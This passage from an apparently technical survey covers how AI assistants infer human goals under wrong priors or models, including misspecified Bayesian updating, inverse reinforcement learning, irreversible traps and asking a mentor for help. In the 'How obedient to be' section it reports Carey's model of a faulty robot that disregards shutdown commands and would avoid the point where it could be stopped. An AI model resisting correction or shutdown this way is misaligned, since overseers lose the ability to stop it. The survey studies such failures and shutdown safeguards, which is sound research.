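| Literal robot, either kind of person | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal person | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic robot, signalling person | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the prior is right, the pragmatic robot does badly with literal people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, and it beats the literal robot on average only if more than 78% of people are signalling. If half of all people actually want the wide shape, the pragmatic robot beats the literal one even when nobody is signalling. The ranking doesn't cover that case, because a literal robot with a wrong prior is no longer the best response to a literal person. Which robot is safer therefore depends on whether the designer has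 more reason to doubt the prior or the assumption that people signal.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step. Some participants earned only their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on another grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The simulated robots had to infer which colours were safe.

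As the ranking predicts, the literal robot was more accurate with people who were trying to teach than the pragmatic robot was with people who weren't. But the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot's model of teaching came from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these recordings.

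One reason is that people differ. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people playing for themselves, but the signalling model was the better fit for only 70% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated people in these proportions, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one at 90%. The participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

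A better model of behaviour might not have helped. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for identifying goals. In the example, one action is equally common under two possible goals. The more predictive model represents this correctly, so under that model the action provides no evidence about the goal. Under the other model, the action wrongly counts as evidence for the second goal, yet the resulting guesses are better.

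This happens because the prior in the example is also wrong, giving the two goals equal probability when the second is twice as common in the data. The mistake in the behaviour model partly offsets the mistake in the prior. With a prior that matched the data, the more predictive model would have been better at both tasks. So a designer who improves the behaviour model but leaves the prior wrong can make the assistant worse.

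Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block game, a literal person who gets the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot can learn to start with a top block next time. If the robot is literal and its prior is below one third, the person can't get the wide shape no matter what they learn.

This reply changes the question, because Milli and Dragan compared robots paired with people whose behaviour was fixed. Only an experiment with people could show whether they would learn the convention, and how many wrong shapes they would put up with first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have so far tested their robot only in simulation. The designer could also just tell people how the robot interprets each move.

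### Different expectations

People usually signal with words, and they keep messages short by relying on the listener to fill in the rest. "Tidy the spare room" is enough for someone who knows a lodger is coming, but it can fail if the listener has different expectations. *Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) examines how much longer messages must be to remain clear despite such differences.

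Let P be the person's prior over the possible meanings and Q the assistant's. Neither knows the other's prior, but the person knows that the two differ by at most a factor of α on every meaning. Compressing a file with a wrong prior is a different problem. As *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014) stresses, both parties then use the same wrong prior, so the message gets longer but nobody misunderstands it.

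The solution by Juba and colleagues uses a shared dictionary that gives each meaning an endless string of random bits. The person sends bits from the start of the intended meaning's string until every other meaning whose string starts with the same bits is more than α² times less probable than the intended one under the person's prior. The assistant then picks the meaning it considers most probable among those whose strings start with the bits it received.

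The assistant always picks correctly, because its prior can raise a rival's probability by at most a factor of α and lower that of the intended meaning by at most another factor of α. Together these can't make up a gap of more than α². The average message length is at most

H(P) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

where H(P), the entropy, is roughly the average length needed if both parties know P.

In the earlier section on coding, a prior weight that was α times too low added at most log₂ α bits. Here the main term is twice that, because the person also doesn't know what the assistant expects. Braverman and Juba (2018) proved in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that this doubling is unavoidable, up to much smaller terms.

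Their hard case has a million possible meanings, one of which the person nearly always intends. The assistant has a shortlist of about a thousand that it considers equally likely, including the right one. If the person knew the shortlist, about 10 bits would be enough to identify the right meaning. But the person doesn't know which meanings are on the shortlist, so a message that must never fail has to distinguish the intended meaning from all million, which takes about 20 bits.

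Messages can be shorter if the person accepts a small chance ε of being misunderstood. Braverman and Juba give a version that adds at most log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits to H(P). The extra bits needed are then at most:

| Priors differ by up to | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8.6 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 times | 21.9 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 41.9 | 27.6 | 24.3 |

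The error-free method may be shorter when the differences are small, but tolerating some errors saves many bits when they are large. Even a millionfold mismatch adds at most 42 bits, about as much information as four choices from a list of a thousand. But no finite α is large enough if the assistant assigns zero probability to the intended meaning.

The version with errors only requires that the assistant not underestimate the probability of any meaning by more than a factor of α. Overestimates do no harm. If the person sets α too low, the limit on errors rises in proportion. Someone who allows for a tenfold difference and 1% errors could be misunderstood up to 10% of the time if the real difference is hundredfold.

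The assistant can save the person much of this effort by replying. Braverman and Juba note that if the assistant can tell the person when to stop, the extra length falls to roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors, which is never more than log₂ α. In the hard case, the message again shrinks to about 10 bits.

The random dictionary is the least realistic part of the method. A real language is not random, and people's beliefs may have shaped it. Haramaty and Sudan (2018), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, found a method that needs no shared randomness. Its message length is at most a constant multiple of

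H(P) + log₂ α + log₂ log₂ N

where N is the number of possible meanings. The last term grows very slowly. Naming one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ Minecraft goals outright takes 1,329 bits, but the double logarithm is only about 10.

These figures are for a single message. As the person sends more messages, the assistant can estimate how often they mean each thing, and the extra length per message eventually disappears. The added detail is most useful in the first few requests, when the assistant knows least about the person.

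## When the true goal is not among those considered

An assistant can still learn a person's true goal if it starts by giving that goal a very low probability, but not if it starts at zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior probability. The posterior still has to add up to one, so all the weight stays on the goals that the assistant did consider, and nearly all of it may end up on a single wrong goal.

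### Certain of the wrong goal

Suppose the drinks assistant again considers only a coffee person and a tea person, who each want their usual drink on 80% of mornings. The real person wants tea when it is cold and coffee otherwise, and 201 mornings of the year are cold. Each wish again changes the odds by a factor of 4, so after a year, 201 wishes for tea and 164 for coffee have multiplied the odds on a tea person by 4³⁷, or about 2 × 10²². Even a prior of a million to one against tea would then make no difference. The assistant keeps serving tea every morning and gets 164 drinks a year wrong, although it could have got every drink right by checking the temperature.

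An observation that the assistant thought impossible would be less dangerous. If the person asked for water, the assistant would know that its list was wrong, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* recommends switching to a safe default behaviour at that point. But the person who follows the weather never does anything the assistant thought impossible, so the assistant gets no such warning.

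*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that, as data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real source. The tea source diverges from how often this person actually wants tea by about 0.23 bits a morning and the coffee source by 0.43, so the posterior concentrates on the tea source. It doesn't show that 0.23 is a poor fit, or that a coin toss would be off by less than 0.01. Jewson points out that more data reduces the influence of a wrong prior but generally can't fix a wrong model.

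The other approaches' guarantees still hold, but they cover only what is on the list. Hedge gets at most about 11 more drinks wrong in a year than always serving tea would, so it could still get 175 wrong. Minimax regret limits the largest regret over the goals the designer included. In the spare room, modest help led to far more regret than the calculated maximum when the person had a goal that nobody had listed.

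### Good predictions, bad decisions

Bayesian updating favors the goal that best predicts the person's behavior, which may not be the goal that leads to the best help. Suppose the assistant considers only a coffee devotee, who wants coffee on 99% of mornings, and an undecided person, who wants tea on 55%. The real person wants coffee on 80%. Each wish for coffee multiplies the odds on the devotee by 0.99/0.45 = 2.2, and each wish for tea divides them by 0.55/0.01 = 55. Over ten typical mornings, with eight wishes for coffee and two for tea, the odds on the devotee fall by a factor of about 5.5. Over many more mornings, the assistant becomes certain that the person is undecided. It then serves tea every day and is wrong 80% of the time, though it would have been wrong only 20% of the time if it had treated the person as a devotee.

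This happens because logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Hedge counts wrong drinks instead, so it would soon settle on coffee. Jewson describes a general family of such methods, which replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with e^(−η × loss) for whatever loss matters to the user. Hedge's weights have this form.

Even if one candidate is the best by both standards, Bayesian updating can miss it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an experiment in which a learner predicted y from x using polynomial curves and assumed that the noise around the curve was the same size everywhere. The right curve was a flat line at zero. About half of the data points had a random x and a noisy y, while the rest had no noise and lay exactly at x = 0 and y = 0. The flat line was among the candidates and had substantial prior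 weight, but after 100 data points the posterior favoured wiggly curves that predicted y badly. Without the points at x = 0 and y = 0, ordinary Bayes did very well.

The wiggly curves agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their average therefore makes precise predictions there and vague ones elsewhere, which fits the uneven noise better than any single curve can. This improves the logarithmic loss but puts the centre of the prediction in the wrong place. Similarly, an assistant could predict someone's actions well using a blend of wrong goals and still choose the wrong help.

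Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to add a learning rate η to Bayes' rule:

posterior(goal) ∝ prior(goal) × (probability of what the person did, given that goal)^η

When η is below 1, each observation has less weight. The SafeBayes algorithm learns η from the data and set it to about 0.4 in this experiment. It clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and did about as well when the model was right.

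But a lower learning rate can't add a missing goal. According to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), if the ordinary and slowed-down posteriors settle at all, they settle on the same candidates, even when the model is wrong. With η at 0.1, the assistant would still end the year giving odds of about 170 to 1 that the person who follows the weather is a tea person. It would also still consider the undecided person more probable than the coffee devotee.

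There is also no accepted way to choose the learning rate η. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method consistently resolved severe misspecification. One recent proposal chooses η by checking whether the posterior's predictions resemble the data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this check can't distinguish between learning rates in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise.

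### Wrong ideas about behaviour

The true goal can also lose when it is on the list, if the assistant misunderstands how the person behaves. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* tested this with a simulated robot that watched a person choose a route across a grid containing lava. The person chose the best route they could, but the robot was wrong about which routes had been open to them. The researchers measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so a lucky mistake could make it negative. The averages over 24 trials of each kind were:

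| Routes the robot thinks the person had | Was the best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. But in the last row, regret reached 24.7 in one trial. In one such example, the person had only bad routes and chose the least bad one. The robot didn't know about the worse route the person had rejected, and it wrongly thought that shorter routes with less lava had been available. It concluded that the person liked lava and long walks. The paper suggests that designers err toward assuming too many options rather than too few, which also tends to leave the robot less confident.

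Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied more generally which errors a behaviour model can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they suppose that the assistant knows exactly how the person behaves but is wrong about the rule that connects behaviour to goals. They then ask whether it would still infer a goal with the same best course of action as the true one. The answer depends on the model:

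- If the assistant assumes that people always act optimally, it can't tolerate any error.
- If it assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, it still finds the best course of action as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about how random the person is.
- Nearly every reasonable model fails if it is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to.

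For example, someone might order a snack that arrives immediately instead of a meal they would like more that takes an hour. If the assistant underestimates their impatience, it infers that they prefer the snack. Restricting the possible goals in advance hardly changes these results, so a better goal prior is unlikely to make up for a wrong behaviour model.

The 2022 paper counts an inferred goal as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how wrong it is, and conclude that a very mild error in the behaviour model can cause a very large error in the goal. Hong and colleagues reached a less pessimistic result. They found that the expected error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model if a condition called strong log-concavity holds, which roughly means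 that the probability of the observed behaviour falls quickly enough as the assumed goal moves away from the best-fitting one.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measured the difference between two goals by comparing their numerical values. On that measure, someone who values coffee 0.001 more than tea is very close to someone who values it 0.001 less, even though one wants coffee and the other wants tea. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero only when two goals rank all courses of action in the same way. But their definition of tolerance covers the worst case over all the goals considered, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary person would be badly misread.

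### Noticing that nothing fits

Instead of only comparing the goals on its list, an assistant can check whether any of them explains what the person did. Bobu and colleagues built this check into the robot arm that could represent its distance from the table but not from the person. When someone pushes the arm, the robot calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. A person who wants the cup lower pushes more or less straight down, so the real push is close to the gentlest one. If they are pushing the arm away from their body and it happens to drop, most of their effort did nothing to lower the cup. The robot's score for the push is

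number of joints / (2 × (squared force of the actual push − squared force of the gentlest push))

For a robot with seven joints, a push with a squared force of 10 scores 3.5 if a squared force of 9 would have been enough, but only 0.44 if 2 would have been enough. The robot converts this score into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about, using recordings of people who corrected known and unknown features. The lower this probability, the less the robot learns from the push.

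Twelve people then corrected the arm as it carried a cup. When they corrected something the robot couldn't represent, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push, and participants reported less unintended learning. When they corrected something the robot could represent, there was no significant difference between the two, so caution did no measurable harm in that case. The method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn that the person wants more space.

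The drinks assistant could run a similar check. If the person were a tea person, the tea source would have a logarithmic loss of about 264 bits over a year. Its loss is 446 bits for the person who follows the weather, more than the 365 bits from predicting with a coin toss. The assistant could conclude that neither source fits and ask the person what they want.

But suppose the designer adds a third kind of person, who wants tea on a random 55% of mornings. This source loses 362 bits, almost exactly the loss expected if it were right, so the check finds no problem. The assistant still serves tea every day and gets 164 drinks wrong.

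Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend the method to full demonstrations and acknowledge this limitation. The more goals a robot considers, the more likely it is that one of them explains any single action, so the robot may mistake a missing goal for slight noise. It then needs many varied observations to find that no single goal explains them all. Here, comparing cold mornings with warm ones would reveal the problem at once, but only if someone had recorded the temperature.

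A robot can also assume less about what a correction means. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treated each of 876 corrections by 120 people as evidence that the new movement was better than what the robot had been about to do, but not necessarily the best possible. The method also assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse just before the person stepped in. Comparing the new movement with the robot's planned one was particularly useful for inferring goals, while the moments before a correction were useful for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two did well at both, even for people outside the training data. The method makes the robot less likely to misread a correction, but it doesn't deal with missing goals, since the candidate goals were points on a one-centimetre grid.

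### Keeping track of biases

If an assistant knows that people have biases, it can estimate a person's biases along with their goal. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, tested this on simulated people planning a day trip from a list of 100 sights. About half of them refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. When such a person turns down a distant museum, an assistant that doesn't know about the bias may infer that they dislike museums.

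De Peuter and Kaski's assistant kept probabilities for every combination of tastes and biases, and it could only make suggestions. After 11 interactions, it did significantly better than assistants that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did. In a second test, simulated shopkeepers decided how much stock to produce but overestimated or underestimated demand. Their average total rewards were:

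| Assistance | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watches, infers the goal, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Acts, but hands back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Makes suggestions | 185.5 |
| Makes suggestions and sometimes acts | 175.0 |
| Knows the goal and acts | 187.6 |

De Peuter and Kaski think suggestions worked well largely because people ignored the bad ones. In the day-trip test, the assistant's sample of possible tastes was too small to include the true ones exactly, so late in the task it became confident and wrong. Its bad suggestions did little harm, whereas an assistant that acted directly would have spoiled the plan. Suggestions lose this advantage if people tend to accept bad ones.

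The simulated people also followed the assistant's behaviour model, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people have a bias that the designer failed to list. An assistant can't always tell a bias from a taste by behaviour alone. Someone who never visits distant museums may dislike museums or may never consider distant places. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem in general. The designer has to supply some assumptions about biases, and a list of biases can be incomplete, just as a list of goals can.

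### The price of a longer list

When the assistant gets full feedback after every attempt, considering more goals raises the bound on its regret surprisingly little. If the designer gives Hedge 1,000 equally weighted rules instead of two, including "tea when it is cold", the bound over a year rises from 11 drinks to about 36. But the best rule for the person who follows the weather now gets no drinks wrong instead of 164, so the most wrong drinks they can expect falls from 175 to 36. The guarantee for someone who always wants tea gets worse by about 25 drinks.

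A longer list of possible goals is riskier for an assistant that acts once and follows minimax regret. A single far-fetched goal can make it do nothing, as in the spare room example, unless the designer caps the weight given to such goals.

### How obedient to be

A missing goal also affects whether an assistant should follow orders. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. A robot with the right model can do better than a blindly obedient one by inferring what the person wants, but only if it sometimes disobeys.

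In their simulations, the person's goal was a set of weights on features of each action. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right model, and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that lacked some of the features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had just followed orders. A designer who isn't sure which features matter should therefore risk including irrelevant ones rather than leave out any that matter.

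These robots chose the weights under which the person's orders so far were most probable, without using a prior. Such a robot will follow the first order it receives if that order is the best choice under some set of weights, while a robot with a prior may refuse.

Milli and colleagues used this to test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first it received. With the right features, it should have followed nearly all of them. If it would have refused several, some of the orders make no sense under any weights it can represent, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

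An error in a robot's model can also make it disregard correction altogether. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program and treats the possible values as 2 and 54. It takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both values are more than 1. In one game in twenty, the robot is faulty and the true value is −50. These games lower the average value by 2.5, which is more than the other games can add, so the average is negative no matter what the person does.

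A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it only as evidence about whether the value is 2 or 54, and either is better than stopping. If the designer adds a fixed rule that the robot must obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. The average is then 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the point where the person could stop it, if it can.

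Earlier proofs that an uncertain robot will accept correction, including one for the "off-switch game", assume that the robot's posterior is right. Carey points out that a wrong prior could cause the same failure as the sign error, and that protecting a robot against some errors leaves it exposed to others. Carey therefore argues for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole prior being right. The payoffs in the game are invented, so they don't show how likely such a failure is. But a robot with a fixed rule for shutdown commands keeps most of the benefit that Milli and colleagues found in disobedience, because it can still use its own judgement about other orders.

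### People who are still finding out what they like

All these methods assume that the person has a goal and roughly knows what it is. Someone arranging a new desk may be trying out layouts to see which they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this as a game with repeated rounds:

1. The person suggests an option, based on how earlier ones turned out.
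2. The robot sees the suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result, which the robot doesn't see.

If the person already knows the best option and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whatever they have suggested most often. Its expected total regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. With someone who is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. A person whose first cup of tea was badly made may ask for coffee from then on, and a robot that copies their most frequent request will never bring them tea again. If the person tends to suggest whatever has worked best so far, the robot can solve this by occasionally trying each option for them, less and less often over time.

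Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four options, each of which either succeeded or failed. They trained one robot for each way of learning and another that assumed the person already knew the best option. Compared with no help, the robots changed the number of successes by:

| How the person learns | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
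| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning made things worse for four of the five learners. In a separate test, for three of the learners, its estimates after five choices were less accurate than its prior because it had treated their exploratory choices as evidence of settled tastes.

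The learner that switches after every failure learns badly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion shows the robot whether the last option succeeded. With help, this learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. When the designer didn't know how people learn, a robot that assumed they usually pick the best option so far was a fairly safe choice. It helped all four imperfect learners, by between 0.33 and 2.13 successes. The learners were simple algorithms, though, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to people.

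In this game, each option has a fixed average value, which the person discovers by trying it. Real tastes can also change with experience, as when someone comes to like tea by drinking it. In that case, an assistant that keeps bringing tea helps create the preference it later satisfies. We can include the resulting enjoyment when we calculate policy regret, but that wouldn't settle whether the assistant should have changed the person's taste.

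## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and when to ask first

The spare-room assistant gets one attempt, and if it guesses wrong it can't get the timber back from the dump. Most of the guarantees in earlier sections don't cover a loss like this. They limit average regret over many rounds, so an early mistake matters less the longer the assistant works. That holds only if the mistake doesn't change what is possible in later rounds.

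### The wrong valve

Suppose an assistant has to open one of two unlabelled valves in a greenhouse every day. One waters the plants, and each day of watering is worth 1. The other releases weedkiller, after which nothing will ever grow and every day is worth 0, whichever valve the assistant opens. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses an abstract version of this example and calls the ruined state a trap.

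No learning rule can solve the problem, because whatever the assistant does on the first day, it has at least a one-half probability of releasing the weedkiller under some arrangement of the valves. Under that arrangement it loses on average at least 182 units over a year and at least 1,825 over ten years, so the average loss per day never falls.

Ordinary regret leaves out most of this loss, as it did with the intrusive suggestion that made someone ignore the assistant. It comes to only 1 for the year, because both valves are equally useless once the plants are dead. Policy regret counts all 365 units that the person has lost. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and points out that under some common definitions, an agent that enters hell still counts as successful, because it does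 as well there as anyone could.

Kosoy describes two standard ways to avoid the problem. Some proofs assume that the environment has no traps, and others assume that it resets at intervals. These assumptions suit training in a simulator, but not surgery or operating a spacecraft. Learners built on them tend to fall into every trap they meet, because they keep trying things at random. Suppose the greenhouse assistant happens to start with the right valve but, to keep learning, picks one at random on 1% of days. It has an 84% chance of killing the plants within a year.

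### Predicting well and acting badly

The assistant therefore needs some prior knowledge, and one might hope that a broad enough prior would be sufficient. The broadest candidate is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and more weight to those that shorter programs can simulate. Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors.

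For pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters. Switching to another language changes the total number of errors in predicting a computable sequence of zeros and ones by at most a constant. As with the mixture bound, this is because each language can simulate the other with a program of fixed length, so each prior gives every source at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other gives it.

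*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that nothing similar holds for action. It studies AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that plans by expected value under a universal prior. For nearly any routine, the paper constructs a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

Take rewards between 0 and 1, and any routine that a computer could carry out. The "dogmatic" prior puts about 91% of its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine, and pays 0 forever once it departs from it. The other 9% goes to an ordinary universal prior. Two things follow:

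- While the agent keeps to the routine, both parts of the prior make identical predictions, so no observation ever changes the 91%.
- Departing from the routine is worth at most 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0 = 0.09. The agent therefore stays with any routine that it expects to earn more than 0.1, even if another would earn nearly 1.

This prior is an excellent predictor. The ordinary universal prior keeps a weight of 9% in it, so the mixture bound limits the extra logarithmic loss to 3.5 bits in total, however long the agent runs. But an agent that uses this prior to choose its actions can lose 0.9 at every step forever, because it correctly learns what happens when it follows its routine and never finds out what else it could have done.

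Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the agent plans ahead, a dogmatic prior can make it predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because a threat of future punishment has no effect on it.

This is a more extreme version of the silent tea drinker case. The agent never tries an alternative because it thinks the attempt would be fatal. That would be sensible if it were right.

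Admissibility doesn't exclude such behaviour either. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is admissible across all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. They regard the dogmatic priors as unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that the chosen language be easy to translate into some reference language doesn't solve the problem, because the reference language must then be chosen.

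The usual way to correct a biased prior is to explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that does this and eventually acts well on average in every computable environment, but it must take actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by entering a trap, because no other action would do better there.

### Letting the person take the risky step

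The greenhouse problem disappears if the person is willing to open the valve once while the assistant watches. Kosoy turns this into a general method in which the assistant can hand any single step to an advisor. The assistant works as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves.
2. It draws one hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best plan under it for a fixed number of steps, as in Thompson sampling.
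3. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor might take the planned action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the assistant takes it. Otherwise it lets the advisor act, and watches.
4. It updates the posterior and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

The advisor must never take an action that destroys value in the long run, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Someone who chooses at random among safe actions could meet these conditions, so the assistant can end up doing much better than its advisor.

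Ignoring constants, Kosoy's bounds for an assistant that plans about 10,000 steps ahead are of order 1,000 for regret and of order 10 for the number of steps it hands over to an advisor. But the constants are so large that, with ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the assistant plans some 28 million steps ahead, even if the unspecified leading constant is 1.

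The method protects against traps only if the true hypothesis is on the list and stays there. Kosoy gives all hypotheses equal weight at the start. If a designer gave the true one a weight below the threshold, the assistant would drop it immediately and might treat a fatal action as safe. The method also assumes the assistant knows the reward of each state, so it addresses uncertainty about what actions lead to, but not about what the person wants.

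Plaut and colleagues remove this last assumption. Their agent never sees a reward and learns only from what a mentor does when asked. It takes an action on its own only if the mentor took that action in a similar enough earlier situation. Otherwise, it asks. The agent is guaranteed to get about as much total reward as the mentor would have from the same starting point, whatever the rewards are. This suits an assistant that doesn't know the person's goal, although it only guarantees that the assistant will do about as well as the person would have done alone.

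This agent assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that it can measure similarity perfectly. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall toward zero only if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

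Even then, the need to ask may decline slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and more than 500,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

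### Assuming the worst plausible world

An assistant can also decide when to be careful by looking at the worst case among the hypotheses it takes seriously. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that keeps the most probable models of the world under its posterior until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. This resembles the robust Bayes rules described earlier, except that the posterior determines which models to consider.

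In the spare-room case, if we treat each goal as a model of the world, the prior of 0.9 on goal A alone falls short of the threshold β = 0.95, so the agent keeps both goals and chooses modest help. With a prior of 0.99, it keeps only goal A and empties the room. A pessimistic agent can therefore be overconfident too, unless the designer sets β higher than any confidence the agent is likely to have by mistake.

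The agent can also defer to a mentor for a step. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

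Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c is the weight of a twin world relative to it. The twin is identical to the true world until the event occurs, and gives no reward afterwards. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the twin keeps the same posterior weight relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the models the agent considers, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero.

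Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also relies on a world that punishes anything new, which keeps their agent in a bad routine. The same construction keeps the pessimistic agent away from disasters that nobody thought to describe, but this agent has a mentor who can show it that something new is harmless.

The agent gives up initiative in return, because it won't try a good new idea until the mentor has tried it. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor already takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the better one.

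The required level of pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. A designer wouldn't know either number, though letting the mentor act alone at first would raise the effective value of w. The proof also requires that the true world have positive prior weight and that the agent's observed rewards never fall below some small positive amount. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes, and computing the posterior is infeasible for any rich set of models.

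### Keeping options open until the answer arrives

If the person will explain later what they want, the assistant can wait, as in the delayed-specification assistance games from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The paper compares the assistant to an empty restaurant, where the staff don't know what the first customer will order and should prepare for several possibilities.

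Suppose that at each step the person has a fixed probability p of revealing the goal. The assistant then does best if, until it hears, it treats the reward in each state s as

(1 − p) × average reward of s + p × average value of the best plan starting from s

Both averages are over the goal prior. The assistant also multiplies its usual discount factor by 1 − p, so it discounts the future more heavily. The second term rewards the assistant for being able to serve many goals. Because the formula depends only on the current state, it turns planning under uncertainty into an ordinary planning problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

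In the spare room, suppose the assistant can box up the tools and wait for a call, but each hour's delay takes 1% off the value of the finished room. At a prior of 0.9, emptying the room at once is worth 7, so waiting is better if the average wait for the call is under about 42 hours. At 0.99, emptying the room seems to be worth 9.7, and the assistant waits only if it expects the call within about 3 hours. At 0.999, it won't wait even one hour to find out for certain.

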